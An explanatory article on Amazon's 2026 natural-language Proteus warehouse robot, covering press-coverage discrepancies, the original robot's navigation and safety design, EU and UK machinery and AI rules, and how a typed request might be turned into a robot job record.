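# Amazon's plain-language Proteus warehouse robot and its €10 billion European investment

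## What Amazon announced and showed in June 2026

Proteus is a low, wheeled robot that carries carts of packages inside Amazon's warehouses. On June 4, 2026, Amazon unveiled a new generation of it at Delivering the Future, a company event at its Dartford warehouse, just east of London. Amazon said employees will direct the new robot in conversational language and that it can work anywhere on a site where something needs moving. The 2022 version stays in the areas where trucks load and unload. Amazon was then piloting the new Proteus in its laboratories and planned to put it to work in Europe in the first half of 2027. The robot is part of a plan to invest more than €10 billion in Amazon's European warehouses and add 25,000 jobs there over the coming years.

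### From one truck to the next

Amazon calls its large warehouses fulfillment centers. Workers unload goods from trucks at the inbound dock, and other workers stow them on shelves. When a customer orders an item, one worker picks it off the shelf and another packs it. A sorting machine separates the packages by destination, and trucks take them away from the outbound dock. The dock area is where goods enter and leave the building.

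Much of this is still manual. Thousands of people work each day at Dartford, which Amazon labels LCY3, according to Euronews (2026). They check items, pick orders from towers of inventory and pack them at more than 200 stations on each floor. The packages then move along a sorter that covers 180 km a day. According to Trans.info's *Amazon puts €10bn into European fulfilment as same-day delivery race speeds up*, Amazon describes the site as its most speed-sensitive fulfillment center in the world, which may be why the company chose it as a showcase.

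The goods change containers along the way. Loose items travel in totes, which are open plastic bins that fit on a conveyor. Packed parcels go into GoCarts, which are tall wheeled carts with no motor. A person or a machine loads each GoCart. In 2022 Amazon was testing a robotic arm, Cardinal, that picked one package out of a pile, read its label and placed it in the right cart. Proteus then slides under the loaded cart, which can weigh close to 400 kg, lifts it off the floor and carries it to the truck.

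Carts and containers also need moving at many points far from the trucks. STARK, a robotic arm that Amazon showed at the same event, lifts full totes off a conveyor and sets them on carts, which then need to be moved. Amazon listed the new Proteus's tasks as moving containers as they arrive, transferring them between workstations and helping employees at delivery sites, the smaller buildings that vans leave from. These tasks cover most of the path, while the original Proteus covers a short stretch of it.

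### Kiva, drive units and the first Proteus

Amazon entered mobile robotics in 2012 by buying Kiva Systems, which The Robot Report's *Proteus gets natural-language ability as Amazon expands European robot deployments* (2026) classes as a maker of automated guided vehicles. These vehicles follow fixed markers or routes, usually in an area closed to people. Kiva's machines, which Amazon calls drive units, lift a whole set of shelves and bring it to a worker at the edge of the robots' area. The system is fast and fairly simple, but people have to stay off the robots' floor. If something blocks the route, a guided vehicle will typically stop and wait until the route is clear.

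An autonomous mobile robot uses onboard sensors and a map to track its position and plan its own path, so it can drive around a person or a pallet left in the aisle. If it is safe enough, it can share the floor with people, whereas guided vehicles need a fenced-off area.

By June 2022, Amazon had more than 520,000 drive units and over a dozen other types of robot. That month it introduced the original Proteus, calling it its "first fully autonomous mobile robot", and conceded that it had been hard to put robots safely in the same space as people. *The Amazon robots are here* (Mui, 2022) reported that Proteus, unlike earlier models, could operate alongside people and would not be confined to caged-off areas.

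Amazon planned to start the original Proteus in the places where workers handle outbound GoCarts, and said its vision was to automate GoCart handling throughout its network. Four years later, the robot works at 25 fulfillment centers, all in the United States, which is well short of the whole network. That pace is probably relevant to the 2027 date for the new model. Amazon's whole fleet has grown to more than a million robots, according to The Robot Report and Gizmodo's *Amazon Now Has a Warehouse Robot That Understands Human Language*, but that figure covers every type of machine, and Amazon has not published how many of them are Proteus robots.

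Outsiders have at least been able to try the original Proteus. Schwartz (2025), a reporter for *Fortune*, tested one at Amazon's robotics hub in Westborough, Massachusetts, a 350,000-square-foot building where the company designs, tests and manufactures its machines.

### The two generations side by side

Most of the comparison comes from Amazon's own announcement. Its account of how the original Proteus gets its work dates from 2022.

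| | Original Proteus | New Proteus |
|---|---|---|
| Introduced | June 2022 | June 4, 2026 |
| Where it works | Dock areas of fulfillment centers | Anywhere items need moving, in fulfillment centers and delivery sites |
| What it carries | GoCarts of up to nearly 400 kg | Heavy carts and containers; no separate weight limit published |
| How it gets a job | Automatically, from software | From an employee's request in plain language |
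| Status in June 2026 | Deployed at 25 US sites | Laboratory pilot; Europe planned for the first half of 2027 |

Scott Dresser, vice president of Amazon Robotics, said an employee tells the robot what needs doing and it "figures out the priority, the route, the timing." Nearly every outlet carried that line. Dresser also called the robot "your assistant for material movement".

Some of the decisions in Dresser's sentence are newer than others. The original Proteus, introduced four years earlier, already finds its own way around people and obstacles. Deciding priority is a larger claim, because ranking one cart ahead of another requires information about which other carts are waiting and when the trucks leave, which a robot cannot gather from the warehouse floor. Timing depends on the same information. So "it" in Dresser's sentence presumably refers to both the robot in front of the employee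 and the fleet software, the central program that assigns jobs to robots and coordinates their routes. Amazon did not explain how the two divide the work.

The verbs in the announcement also need careful reading. Amazon wrote that it "designed" the new Proteus to understand natural language and to go well beyond the dock, which describes a purpose and would be true even if the robot did the task badly. "Piloted" is a stronger claim because it means that a working system exists and Amazon's staff are trying it out. But Amazon used the word for quite different trials. It first piloted STARK in Barcelona, while it was piloting the new Proteus in its own labs, where the people running the trial can control what is on the floor and who walks across it. Only "deployed" means that a robot is doing commercial work in a building where other work is going on, and in June 2026 Amazon used that word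 in the present tense only for the original Proteus.

Amazon was not very consistent about whether employees could already direct the robot. In its announcement, it wrote that they "will now be able to" do so, which could refer to the present or the future. In a separate roundup of the day's news, Amazon wrote that the robot "can now operate anywhere" on a site and that employees "can now direct" it, but a paragraph later it wrote that the robot was in lab pilots.

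### Typed or spoken

Amazon's announcement doesn't specify whether employees speak or type instructions to the new Proteus. It compares giving the robot a task to communicating with a colleague, and Dresser's "You tell it" suggests speech to most readers. Several outlets understood it to mean speech. The Next Web described the pitch as "that you talk to it" in *Amazon’s new Proteus robot takes plain-language orders, headed to Europe in 2027* (2026), and Gizmodo joked about a Roomba that can talk.

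Elsewhere, Amazon specified that the prompts are text. In its roundup, it described "conversational text-based prompts". Two days after the event, Amazon (2026) wrote in its newsletter that employees can direct the robot with "simple, conversational text prompts". Retail Gazette's *Amazon pumps €10bn into European robotics push* (2026) and PPC Land (2026) both repeated the reference to text.

It seems safest to treat the robot that Amazon announced in June 2026 as one that takes typed instructions, because none of Amazon's three texts from that month mentions a microphone, speech recognition or a spoken reply. "Conversational" describes the style of the instructions, which could be typed or spoken. An employee could still dictate to the robot through a device that turns speech into text. Amazon may well be moving towards speech, since its 2025 plan for such machines mentioned robots that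 "hear".

Typing avoids the problem of picking out one voice over the noise of warehouse conveyors, and it leaves an exact record of what the employee asked for. But the employee needs a screen and a free hand, which someone lifting boxes may not have. Amazon did not say what device employees would type on.

### What visitors to Dartford saw

Amazon invited journalists to Dartford, and those who went gave conflicting accounts of which robot they saw.

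Davey (2026), in *Amazon unveils new AI warehouse robot in $12 billion Europe push*, reported from Dartford for Reuters that Amazon had "showcased the next-generation Proteus robot". The accompanying Reuters photograph shows Proteus robots in a demonstration, but they are not identified by generation in the caption. Dawn's *Amazon unveils robotic AI warehouse in UK* (2026) included an AFP photograph captioned as the next-generation Proteus at work on the second day of the event. However, Euronews wrote that it "saw the previous generation of Proteus" at the site.

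Euronews is probably right that the robot on view was the original Proteus. Photo agencies often write captions from the organizer's press material, which was all about the new robot, and no press release would have told the Euronews reporter that the machine was the old one. The Euronews account also fits with the new Proteus still being in the laboratory. All the accounts could be true if Amazon had both generations in the building, but Amazon's own texts don't show whether it did. If Euronews is right, Amazon must have brought in a robot for the event, since it lists no European site among those where the original Proteus works.

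Even if AFP's caption is correct and a new Proteus carried a cart across the floor at Dartford, that tells us little about whether it can understand language, because a robot following a typed sentence looks the same as one following ordinary software. To show the new ability, Amazon would have to let someone write a request, preferably one the engineers had not seen beforehand, and let the audience watch what the robot did. Davey, The Next Web, The Robot Report, Trans.info and Min (2026) describe no such demonstration. The only evidence in their coverage that a Proteus can act on a sentence is Amazon's statement that it can. Min, who covered the event for Euronews in *Amazon pledges €10 billion for Europe with 25,000 new jobs*, wrote that the company says the robot "will be able to" understand instructions.

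The statement may still be true. Current language models can easily turn a short written request into a structured order, and Amazon has the means to build such a system. But the Dartford coverage doesn't establish how well the robot does this or how often it gets the wrong cart.

### Slips in the coverage

Some errors have spread from the June reports, and a few of them change the story.

The most common error in press coverage was to describe the new Proteus as if it were already in use. PPC Land wrote that it "now accepts natural language commands", and Gizmodo wrote in its headline that Amazon "now has" a robot that understands human language. This wording came more or less directly from Amazon's roundup. Both articles went on to report the laboratory pilot correctly, but a reader who stopped early would think that Amazon had released a product. The Next Web stated plainly that the robot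 "is not shipping yet."

The title of Engadget's *Amazon's new Proteus warehouse robot is fully autonomous* misidentifies what is new. Amazon called the original Proteus "fully autonomous" in 2022, meaning that it could move around a building without a fixed track or a driver. The change in 2026 is in how the robot gets its work. As Engadget's article correctly explains, such robots used to need custom software to command them, and employees can now assign the tasks in plain language. If anything, the new robot brings an employee back into the process, because a person now starts the job by asking for it.

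The Robot Report says 24 US sites have the original Proteus, while Amazon's announcement, Davey's story and The Next Web say 25. The Robot Report attributed its figure to Amazon, so the company may have corrected the number that day.

Euronews reported that the new robot can lift up to 400 kg. Amazon gave its figure, "close to 400 kilograms", for the carts that the original Proteus moves. About the new robot, Amazon wrote only that it also moves heavy carts. The limit may well be the same, but Amazon has not published it.

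### What Amazon left out, and where the pilot stands

Amazon disclosed very little about how Proteus understands people, although that is the robot's selling point. It credited "advances in AI". PPC Land observed that the company did not say what kind of model powers the conversational interface. It is also unknown whether the model runs on the robot, on a computer in the building or in a distant data center, which would affect how quickly the robot responds and what happens when the network fails.

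Amazon did not name the languages either. By Min's list, its European fulfillment network includes the UK, Germany, France, Italy, Spain, Poland, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, each with a different main language. Warehouses also tend to employ immigrants, who may write the local language with mistakes or mix it with their own. A robot that handles tidy English in an American laboratory has not yet been tested on such writing, and the June texts do not show whether Amazon's pilot includes it.

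The most important number Amazon has not published is the robot's error rate. It has not said how many requests the robot has received in the pilot or how many it carried out correctly. Nor has it explained what the robot does when a request is ambiguous. If an employee types that the carts by the door should go to packing, and there are two doors, the robot could ask, guess or refuse, and employees would have to work with it differently in each case.

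Amazon also did not say how many robots it will deploy, what each one costs, or which sites will get them first. Min noted that the company did not name all the fulfillment centers that will receive money under the wider plan. "Deployment in Europe" in the first half of 2027 could therefore mean anything from a handful of robots in one building to a launch in several countries.

Little news of the pilot has appeared since June. *Warehouse Robots At Your Service* (2026), in the July issue of the trade magazine Inbound Logistics, repeated that the new Proteus was in Amazon's labs. A later copy of Amazon's roundup, shown beside links to company stories from October 2026, has the same sentence about lab pilots and the same date for Europe. This is weak evidence that nothing had changed by the autumn, because companies seldom revise old announcements and the sentence may be left over from June.

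The planned deployment period begins in January 2027, so as of early December 2026 Amazon has not missed a deadline. The robot will next go into a working warehouse, which The Next Web said is what the rollout "will actually test". Working warehouses are less orderly than laboratories. When a reporter for Fortune (2024) visited MQY1, a robot-heavy Amazon site of 3.6 million square feet outside Nashville, the tour started late because staff were fixing a robotic system that had gone down.

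## How the original Proteus works, and what Europe requires of the new one

The original Proteus has moved carts in working warehouses for several years, starting near Nashville, and Amazon's engineers have explained a good deal about how it works. Amazon has published much less about the new robot's hardware, but its physical job is the same, in more of the building. It has to get under a cart and carry it somewhere without hitting anyone. The older robot is therefore the best guide to what the new one will need and to what Amazon will have to prove about it under European law.

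### One cart move, step by step

According to an Amazon profile, the original Proteus gets its orders from the warehouse management system, the software that coordinates the people and machines in the building. For example, the system sends an order when a truck is arriving and needs a cart. The robot then drives to the carts, tracking its position on the map using simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM).

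This gets the robot to the right part of the floor, but not exactly under a cart. The robot is about 20 cm tall and has to fit beneath the load, and whoever last handled the cart may have left it slightly out of place. John Enright, a principal engineer at Amazon Robotics, explained the next steps in a video a few months after the 2022 launch. Wessling reported in *How Amazon developed precision autonomy for Proteus AMR* that the robot finds the cart with a high-precision lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

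The robot then drives a small S-shaped curve to remove any sideways error, because a robot on ordinary wheels, like a car, can't slide sideways. It turns toward the cart's center line and then back by the same angle, so it ends up pointing the same way as before but a little to one side. If both turns follow a circle of radius R through an angle θ, the robot shifts sideways by 2R(1 − cos θ) and moves forward by 2R sin θ. With an illustrative radius of half a meter, correcting a 5 cm error requires two turns of about 18 degrees and 31 cm of free floor in front of the cart.

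After the curve, the robot drives straight under the cart and lifts it. Finishing the steering first makes sense because there is little room to correct course under the cart. A robot that enters 2 degrees off line will be 3.5 cm off to one side after a meter.

The robot carries the cart on its back to a storage position marked by a floor target that Amazon calls a "fiducial plus". A fiducial is a marker of known shape and position. The robot measures its position relative to the marker and adjusts by millimeters before it puts the cart down. This probably lets Amazon park carts close together, and it makes the next pickup easier.

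The floor targets seem to conflict slightly with Amazon's profile, which says that Proteus needs no stickers, unlike robots such as Titan that follow a grid of them. Both accounts can be true if Proteus finds its own way and uses the targets only at the end of a trip. Amazon may also have stopped using the targets since 2022. If the new Proteus still needs them, someone has to install one wherever a cart must be placed precisely, and an employee who sends a cart anywhere else could not expect the same accuracy.

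### Sensors, the safety bubble and SIL 2

The robot has a safety layer, separate from its navigation software, that keeps it from hitting people. This layer slows or stops the robot when someone is too close, whatever its task. Navigation software is large, and engineers change it often. Because the safety layer does less, engineers can test it more thoroughly, and they don't have to repeat all of the tests each time they improve the navigation.

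Enright said the design uses "diverse and redundant sensing modalities" so that Amazon can guarantee some of the vehicle's behavior. Redundant sensors cover the same area, so the robot can still sense that area if one fails. Diverse sensors work on different physical principles, so dust or glare is less likely to interfere with all of them. Enright mentioned lidar, and a technician in Amazon's profile described cleaning the cameras during a maintenance check every 13 weeks. Amazon has not published a full list of sensors or said which ones belong to the safety layer.

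The most detailed public account of the circuits is *Designing Proteus* (2024), a marketing piece by Texas Instruments, which sells Amazon the chips. According to the piece, two of the company's processors, the TDA4VM and the DRA821, help maintain a "safety bubble", a protective boundary around the robot. Each contains a "safety island", a section that checks the hardware and can trigger a correction or shut the robot down if it finds an anomaly. The TDA4VM works with a separate microcontroller. A supplier should know which of its parts are in the robot, so this is decent evidence of the design. It is much weaker evidence of how well the design works, because Texas Instruments gave no test results.

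Accounts differ on what happens when someone enters the bubble. Texas Instruments wrote that the robot can reroute, while Amazon wrote that it stops quickly when something comes too close. In a launch video that Fortune (2022) described, the robot shines a green beam ahead and waits if a person steps into the beam's range. Amazon also says the robot chirps when something is in front of it. These accounts are consistent if the robot reroutes around people who are far away and stops for people who are near. Many mobile robots work similarly, slowing when someone enters an outer zone and stopping when someone enters an inner one.

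Texas Instruments also wrote that Proteus has "SIL 2 safety certification". SIL stands for Safety Integrity Level, a four-step scale from the international standard IEC 61508. For a safety function in constant use, SIL 2 means an average of one dangerous failure every one million to ten million hours. A dangerous failure leaves the function unable to work when needed. The standard also sets rules for how engineers specify, build and test the function.

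According to Amazon's profile, the robot works two shifts of about ten hours each per day, or about 7,300 hours a year. At the highest failure rate SIL 2 allows, one robot would have a dangerous failure about every 137 years, and a fleet of 1,000 would have about seven a year. Few of these failures would injure anyone, because a person would have to be in the robot's path before anyone noticed the fault.

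The SIL 2 rating applies to a particular safety function rather than to a whole robot, and Texas Instruments named neither the function nor the certifier. The rating concerns equipment failures, but a laser scanner that sweeps one flat plane near the floor can work perfectly and still miss an arm or a fork above that plane. The rating also does not cover whether the robot picks the right cart, whether the parcels are stable, or whether the aisle is wide enough. Texas Instruments wrote that the processors support standards up to SIL 3, but the robot's rating depends on the whole chain from the sensor to the brake. Texas Instruments published its account in September 2024, so the certificate is evidence about the original Proteus only.

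### How much room a robot needs to stop

Even a robot that detects a person instantly needs some floor to stop on. It keeps going at full speed while its circuits react, and then it brakes:

d = vt + v²/(2a)

Here d is the stopping distance, v the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. Amazon has not published these values for Proteus, so the numbers below are illustrative. At 1.5 m/s, roughly a brisk walking pace, with a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking of 1 m/s², the robot travels 0.45 m before it begins to brake and 1.125 m while braking, a total of about 1.58 m. At half the speed it needs about 0.51 m, less than a third of that distance, because braking distance grows with the square of speed. Slowing down near people therefore greatly shortens the stopping distance, and a safety bubble has to be longer when the robot is moving faster.

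The faster robot in this example takes 1.8 seconds to stop, and someone walking toward it at 1.5 m/s covers another 2.7 m in that time. The robot would have to detect that person about 4.3 m away to stop before they met. If the robot were moving at half the speed, it would have to detect them about 2.1 m away.

A heavy cart lengthens the stopping distance. Amazon says some carts weigh up to 800 pounds (363 kg) and that the robot can lift nearly 900 pounds (408 kg). If the load doubles the total mass and the braking force stays the same, deceleration halves and the stopping distance in the example rises from 1.58 m to 2.7 m. Stronger brakes would only partly solve the problem, because a tall cart full of loose parcels can tip or spill if the robot stops too sharply.

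Blind corners also limit speed. If shelving hides everything more than 1 m ahead, the robot in the example can go no faster than about 1.15 m/s and still stop in time for a stationary person. With half a meter of view, the limit is about 0.74 m/s. A dock usually has fewer such corners than the aisles around shelves and packing stations. In its account of early trials near Nashville, Amazon described Proteus driving carts across "the open floor of an outbound dock".

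A robot that is safe in crowded aisles may still not get much done. In Vision Systems Design's *Amazon is Testing an Autonomous and Collaborative Robot* (2022), Tom Brennan, president of the machine-vision company Artemis Vision, said that such robots move more slowly than people and create choke points when they stop at obstacles. If a stray box blocks the way, the robot waits for an employee to move it. He added that most existing warehouses don't have aisles wide enough for the robots, and that wider aisles may not be worth the cost.

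Brennan was speaking about the whole class of robots, and he thought these problems had to be solved before anyone used the robots in production. Amazon has since put the original Proteus to work at 25 sites, so the problems are evidently manageable on docks. Amazon manages them partly by employing "floor monitors" to keep the area around the robots clear of objects and spills. To use the robot across a whole site, Amazon would have to either extend that work or build a robot that handles clutter better, and it has not said which it plans to do. Brennan's point about aisles still applies because it concerns the buildings.

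Amazon has described testing a new robot on one small part of a site's process, then on another part of the same site, and only then at more sites. If it follows this usual method in Europe, the first robots there will probably not roam a whole building.

### The truck standard and the Machinery Regulation

ISO 3691-4 is the international safety standard for driverless industrial trucks, a category that includes automated guided vehicles and autonomous mobile robots. To comply, a manufacturer must show that the truck detects people in its path and stops in time, even when fully loaded. The standard grades safety functions by performance level, and the level for detecting people roughly corresponds to safety integrity level (SIL) 2.

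The standard also covers the site. The robot normally needs about half a meter of clearance on each side of its route, so that nobody gets trapped against a wall or a rack. Where there is less, the site has to treat the area as a hazard zone and take extra precautions, such as lower speeds. An older building may need many of these zones. Someone then has to check the system in the building where it will run, because a certificate for the robot alone does not show that it is safe in every aisle at Dartford.

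Companies follow ISO standards voluntarily, but EU law governs machine safety. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from January 20, 2027, according to both *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) from EUROGIP, a French body that works on occupational risks, and *The new European Machinery Regulation* from BAuA, Germany's federal institute for workplace safety. Manufacturers will have no period in which they can choose between the old law and the new one, according to TÜV NORD's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*. Amazon plans to deploy the new Proteus in the first half of 2027, so the new law will cover all but the first 19 days of that window. The date applies to each machine individually, so installing a few robots in early January would not exempt later ones.

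The regulation treats a company that makes a machine and puts it into service for its own use as a manufacturer, so it applies to Amazon even though Amazon builds Proteus for its own warehouses and does not sell it. Amazon therefore has to assess the risks, compile technical documentation, sign a declaration of conformity and attach the CE mark, the sign that a product meets EU requirements. The regulation exempts machines built for research and used temporarily in laboratories. Amazon's current pilot may well fit that description, but a robot doing commercial work in a warehouse would not.

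In most cases a manufacturer can do this assessment itself. The European Parliament lists six categories of machinery that always need an outside assessor. Four are mechanical products such as vehicle lifts. The other two cover safety functions with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning", either as separate components or built into a machine. Driverless trucks are not a category of their own. Amazon can therefore assess the new Proteus itself if fixed, conventionally programmed circuits stop the robot, but an outside body has to examine any self-learning system that does so.

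The difficult case in between is a neural network that engineers train to recognize people, then freeze and install in the safety layer. It learned from data but no longer changes, so manufacturers could dispute whether it counts as self-evolving. This could apply to Proteus, because Texas Instruments listed object detection and classification among the tasks that its processors help with. But the company did not say whether the robot depends on classification to stop.

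BAuA notes that earlier law did not adequately cover AI-driven and autonomous machines. Under the new regulation, an autonomous machine must not act beyond its defined task and movement space, so Amazon has to define in advance what the robot may do and where it may go, however freely employees can phrase their requests. The regulation also introduces a supervisor for autonomous mobile machinery. CEMA, the European association of farm machinery manufacturers, explains that the robot must send this person information and alerts, and that the supervisor can stop and restart it. The supervisor and the employee who types a request could be different people, and Amazon would be unwise to rely on a typed "stop" to stop the robot.

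### AI rules that start in 2028

The EU also has a general law on artificial intelligence, the AI Act of 2024, whose strictest requirements for commercial products apply to AI it classes as "high-risk". AI in machines was due to fall under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation until this July, when the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this. The European Commission must now write the AI requirements for machinery into the Machinery Regulation, and they must apply by August 2, 2028.

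| Date | What starts | Bearing on the new Proteus |
|---|---|---|
| January 20, 2027 | Machinery Regulation | Covers every new Proteus first used in the EU from that day |
| December 2, 2027 | AI Act rules for high-risk uses such as evaluating workers | Relevant only if Amazon used the robot's software to judge or manage employees |
| August 2, 2028 | AI requirements for machinery | Relevant only if AI in the robot counts as high-risk |

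If Amazon keeps to its schedule, the new Proteus will have been working in Europe for at least 13 months when the machinery requirements begin to apply. Those requirements will include rules on training data quality, technical documentation and human oversight. Whether they will also cover robots already in use depends on text the Commission has not yet written.

In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe's Workers*, trade union officials Ståhl and Romani (2026) object to this gap. They imagine a warehouse forklift with an AI system meant to brake before a collision. A colleague steps out from behind some boxes, but the system doesn't recognize the person and never brakes. Nobody can tell afterwards whether the sensors or the training data were to blame, because there is no record. Manufacturers can follow AI Act standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that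 standards can't create protections the law doesn't guarantee.

Their criticism is strongest on the standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), only one of the AI Act standards, on quality management, had appeared as of October 2026, and the rest were still in development. But the gap is narrower than the forklift example suggests. EUROGIP points out that the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full in the meantime, so a manufacturer could not use the missing AI rules to defend a brake that doesn't respond to people. The regulation also requires makers of autonomous machines to record data on safety decisions and keep it for a year, but that record is for the authorities, and a driver or safety representative has no right to it under this rule.

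### Britain's separate rules

Neither EU law applies at Dartford, where Amazon presented its plans. Great Britain still uses the Supply of Machinery (Safety) Regulations 2008, which are based on the older EU directive. According to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Explanatory Memorandum for European Union Legislation* (2026), dated August 3, Britain will continue to recognize EU machinery requirements and the CE mark. So if Amazon qualifies the new Proteus for Germany or Poland, it can use the same robot at Dartford without a second approval.

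The government also intends to update the 2008 rules in line with the EU's Machinery Regulation. It is considering AI requirements as part of that work but has not adopted any, and the Digital Omnibus does not apply in Great Britain. In Northern Ireland, the Machinery Regulation applies directly, including the AI requirements due in 2028. The UK has not decided whether the AI Act should also apply there.

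### Where the language model sits

The language model's position in the robot's software is therefore legally important. AI in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine belongs to a category for which the Machinery Regulation provides outside assessment. The British department expects that relatively few machines currently meet both conditions.

In the Digital Omnibus, the European Union redefined a safety component as one that "fulfils a safety function", or whose failure endangers people or property. AI that serves only for user assistance, automation or convenience does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety. In that case, it counts as a safety component even if its maker describes it as a convenience. Amazon's statement of purpose therefore matters, but it doesn't settle whether the AI is a safety component.

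If the model only turns a typed request into a job record, the structured order specifying what the robot should move and where, it looks like a feature for automation or convenience. A mistake would send the robot to the wrong cart, but the safety layer would still stop it for anyone in the way. The model is a safety component if it can also raise the speed limit, or shrink the safety bubble when an employee types that an aisle is empty, because a misreading could then injure someone. The same holds if Amazon relies on it to interpret warnings such as "someone is behind the cart".

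Amazon would have trouble proving that a model in such a position was safe. Engineers need about three million test hours without a dangerous failure to show, with 95% confidence, that a function fails dangerously less than once in a million hours. One robot running 7,300 hours a year would take more than 400 years to accumulate them. Designers of simpler circuits can calculate much of the risk from the known failure rates of the parts, but nobody has comparable figures for how a language model misreads sentences. If the model changed during the test, the hours already completed would also be much weaker evidence.

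Separation also makes updates easier. Under the Machinery Regulation, a software change can count as a substantial modification if it creates a new hazard or increases a risk in a way the manufacturer did not plan for, and the machine then needs a new assessment. Companies often replace language models. If the model has no influence over the brakes, speed limits or safety sensors, Amazon can much more easily argue that a new version leaves the robot's safety unchanged.

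However, a separate safety layer doesn't remove every danger from a misread request. The robot could park a 363 kg cart in front of a fire exit, or take it up a ramp that is too steep for the load, without coming close enough to a person to trigger the safety bubble. The usual remedy is ordinary software that checks each job from the model against fixed lists of permitted destinations, routes and weights before the robot moves. Amazon has not said whether the new Proteus has such checks, but they would be a practical way to keep the robot within the task and space that the regulation requires Amazon to define.

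## How a plain-language request can become a robot job

In June 2025, a year before it unveiled the new Proteus, Amazon described the idea behind the robot. It announced a team within Amazon Robotics to work on "agentic AI", which carries out tasks in several steps rather than only answering like a simple chatbot. The team would build software that lets robots "hear, understand natural language, reason about it, and act autonomously", and Amazon named Proteus as one of the machines that would benefit.

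The announcement included two sample commands. One was for a robot to move everything in the yellow tote on its left into a gray tote, which Proteus can't do because it has no arm. The other was "Load the trailer with all totes in the loading area." Proteus could do that only if a person or another machine had already put the totes on carts.

Amazon planned to combine vision-language models, which take in images and text and produce text, with "policies that drive robotic actions". In robotics, a policy is whatever turns sensor readings into the next movement. It can be a large neural network or ordinary navigation software, so Amazon's phrase could describe two very different designs.

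Amazon may not have chosen between them by then. Yesh Dattatreya, a senior applied science manager at Amazon Robotics, stressed that the work was at a very early stage, according to SiliconANGLE's *Amazon’s secretive research lab is developing robots with integrated agentic AI software* (2025). The company had not decided what form the robots would take, how many it would deploy, or when. In a company Q&A, Joseph Quinlivan, Amazon's vice president of fulfillment technology and robotics, told staff that language models and agents like those used in its Alexa+ voice assistant would let robots take direction straight from people.

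Amazon has not published the design of the 2026 system, so this section describes the stages usual in research papers and open-source fleet software. Amazon's version may differ. The section follows one example request: "Take the carts at door 12 to packing line 3 before the two o'clock truck." The warehouse details around it are invented.

### From words to an intent

A worker types the request at 12:40. Along with the request, the language model needs information about the building's doors and packing lines, which it has no other way to get. The closest published design to a plain-language cart carrier is in *Natural-Language to Nav2* (Chae, Seo and colleagues, 2026), which connects a language model to standard navigation software for mobile robots. The model receives the operator's sentence, the names registered on the robot's map, the required output format and 15 worked examples. A warehouse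 system would probably add the time and the worker's identity and location, since phrases like "here" and "on your left" depend on where the worker is.

The model first has to identify the worker's intent. *Adaptive Obstacle-Aware Task Assignment and Planning for Heterogeneous Robot Teaming* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2025) includes the prompt its system uses for this step, which lists three intents: adding a task, reporting an obstacle and changing a task's priority. The prompt also gives examples of casual wording, such as "go grab something from point A", which counts as adding a task.

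The door 12 request adds a task too. But the question "Are the carts at door 12 going to packing line 3?" uses nearly the same words and should not make the robot move anything. The model also needs a way to refuse. In Chae and colleagues' design, it can reject an instruction and give a reason code, which would be the right response if someone gave Proteus the yellow tote command.

### Which carts

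The next stage is grounding, which matches the words to particular objects, places and times. The places are easy to match here because "door 12" and "packing line 3" are names on the map. Chae and colleagues use ordinary software to look up the stored position for each name, so the model never has to generate coordinates.

Carts are harder because they move. Suppose the warehouse records show five carts in the lane at door 12. Three carry totes of goods bound for packing line 3, one is empty, and one is on hold because its load is damaged. Taken literally, the request covers all five, but the worker probably means only the three with goods for packing line 3.

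The software can't detect this problem from the sentence alone. *SG-CoT* (2026), a paper on robots that ask for clarification, distinguishes vague wording from ambiguity that comes from the surroundings. "Pick up the cup" is clear if there is one cup, but unclear if there are two or none. The software therefore has to look up the carts before it can tell whether to ask about them.

The records may also be wrong. *PIP-LLM* (2025), which tests language instructions on 12 robots in a simulated warehouse, assumes that the system already has the state of every robot and object. In a real building, someone may push a cart to another lane without scanning it. The robot can catch some of these errors by reading the cart's label before lifting it. A vision-language model could also compare the camera image with the record, which may be one reason Amazon wants such a model on a machine that only moves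 carts.

A sixth cart might arrive at 12:45, after the worker has sent the request. The simplest way to keep the robot from moving a cart nobody asked it to move is to list cart numbers in the job record instead of "the carts at door 12". The worker then has to make a new request for the late cart.

### What "before" means

The deadline has at least three plausible readings. The worker may want the goods packed and loaded onto a truck that leaves at 14:00. If packing takes 35 minutes and loading takes 15, the carts must reach line 3 by 13:10. Or a truck may be due to unload at door 12 at 14:00, so the lane only has to be clear by then. Read literally, the sentence could also mean that the carts should be at line 3 by 14:00.

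The truck schedule may show which reading is right. If the only two o'clock truck is an outbound one at another door, the first reading is by far the most likely. If the schedule doesn't help, the system can use 13:10 as the deadline, because carts that reach line 3 by then satisfy all three readings. But a robot may then rush this job while more urgent carts wait, so it's worth asking the worker when robots are scarce.

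The truck may also be late. *Seeing, Saying, Solving* tackles this kind of precision: *Seeing, Saying, Solving* (2025) translates instructions for warehouse robots into temporal logic, a notation for order and timing that software can check. Let c mean "all three carts are at line 3" and d mean "the truck leaves". Two possible translations are:

F₍₀,₃₀₎ c

¬d U c

The first formula requires c to become true within 30 minutes of the request, however late the truck is. The second requires that the truck does not leave until c is true, so a delay gives the robots more time. Both are valid formulas, and checking them won't show which one the worker meant. Both are probably less useful to a warehouse than a deadline that the software recalculates whenever the truck schedule changes.

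### The finished job record

Open-RMF, open-source software that coordinates robots from different makers, shows what a job record looks like. The Open Source Robotics Foundation's *Supporting a new Task in RMF* gives a sample delivery request with a pickup place, a payload, a quantity and a drop-off place. The sender can address a request to a particular robot or to the best available fleet.

A record for the door 12 job needs a few more fields:

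| Field | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Job type | Move carts | The word "take" |
| Requester and time | Worker 4471, 12:40 | The worker's login |
| Carts | C-208, C-211, C-215 | Cart records, then the worker's confirmation |
| Pickup | Door 12, waiting lane | The map |
| Drop-off | Packing line 3 | The map |
| Deadline | 13:10, tied to the 14:00 departure | Truck schedule, minus 50 minutes for packing and loading |
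| Priority | Normal | Site rules |
| Robot | Not yet assigned | The fleet software fills this in |

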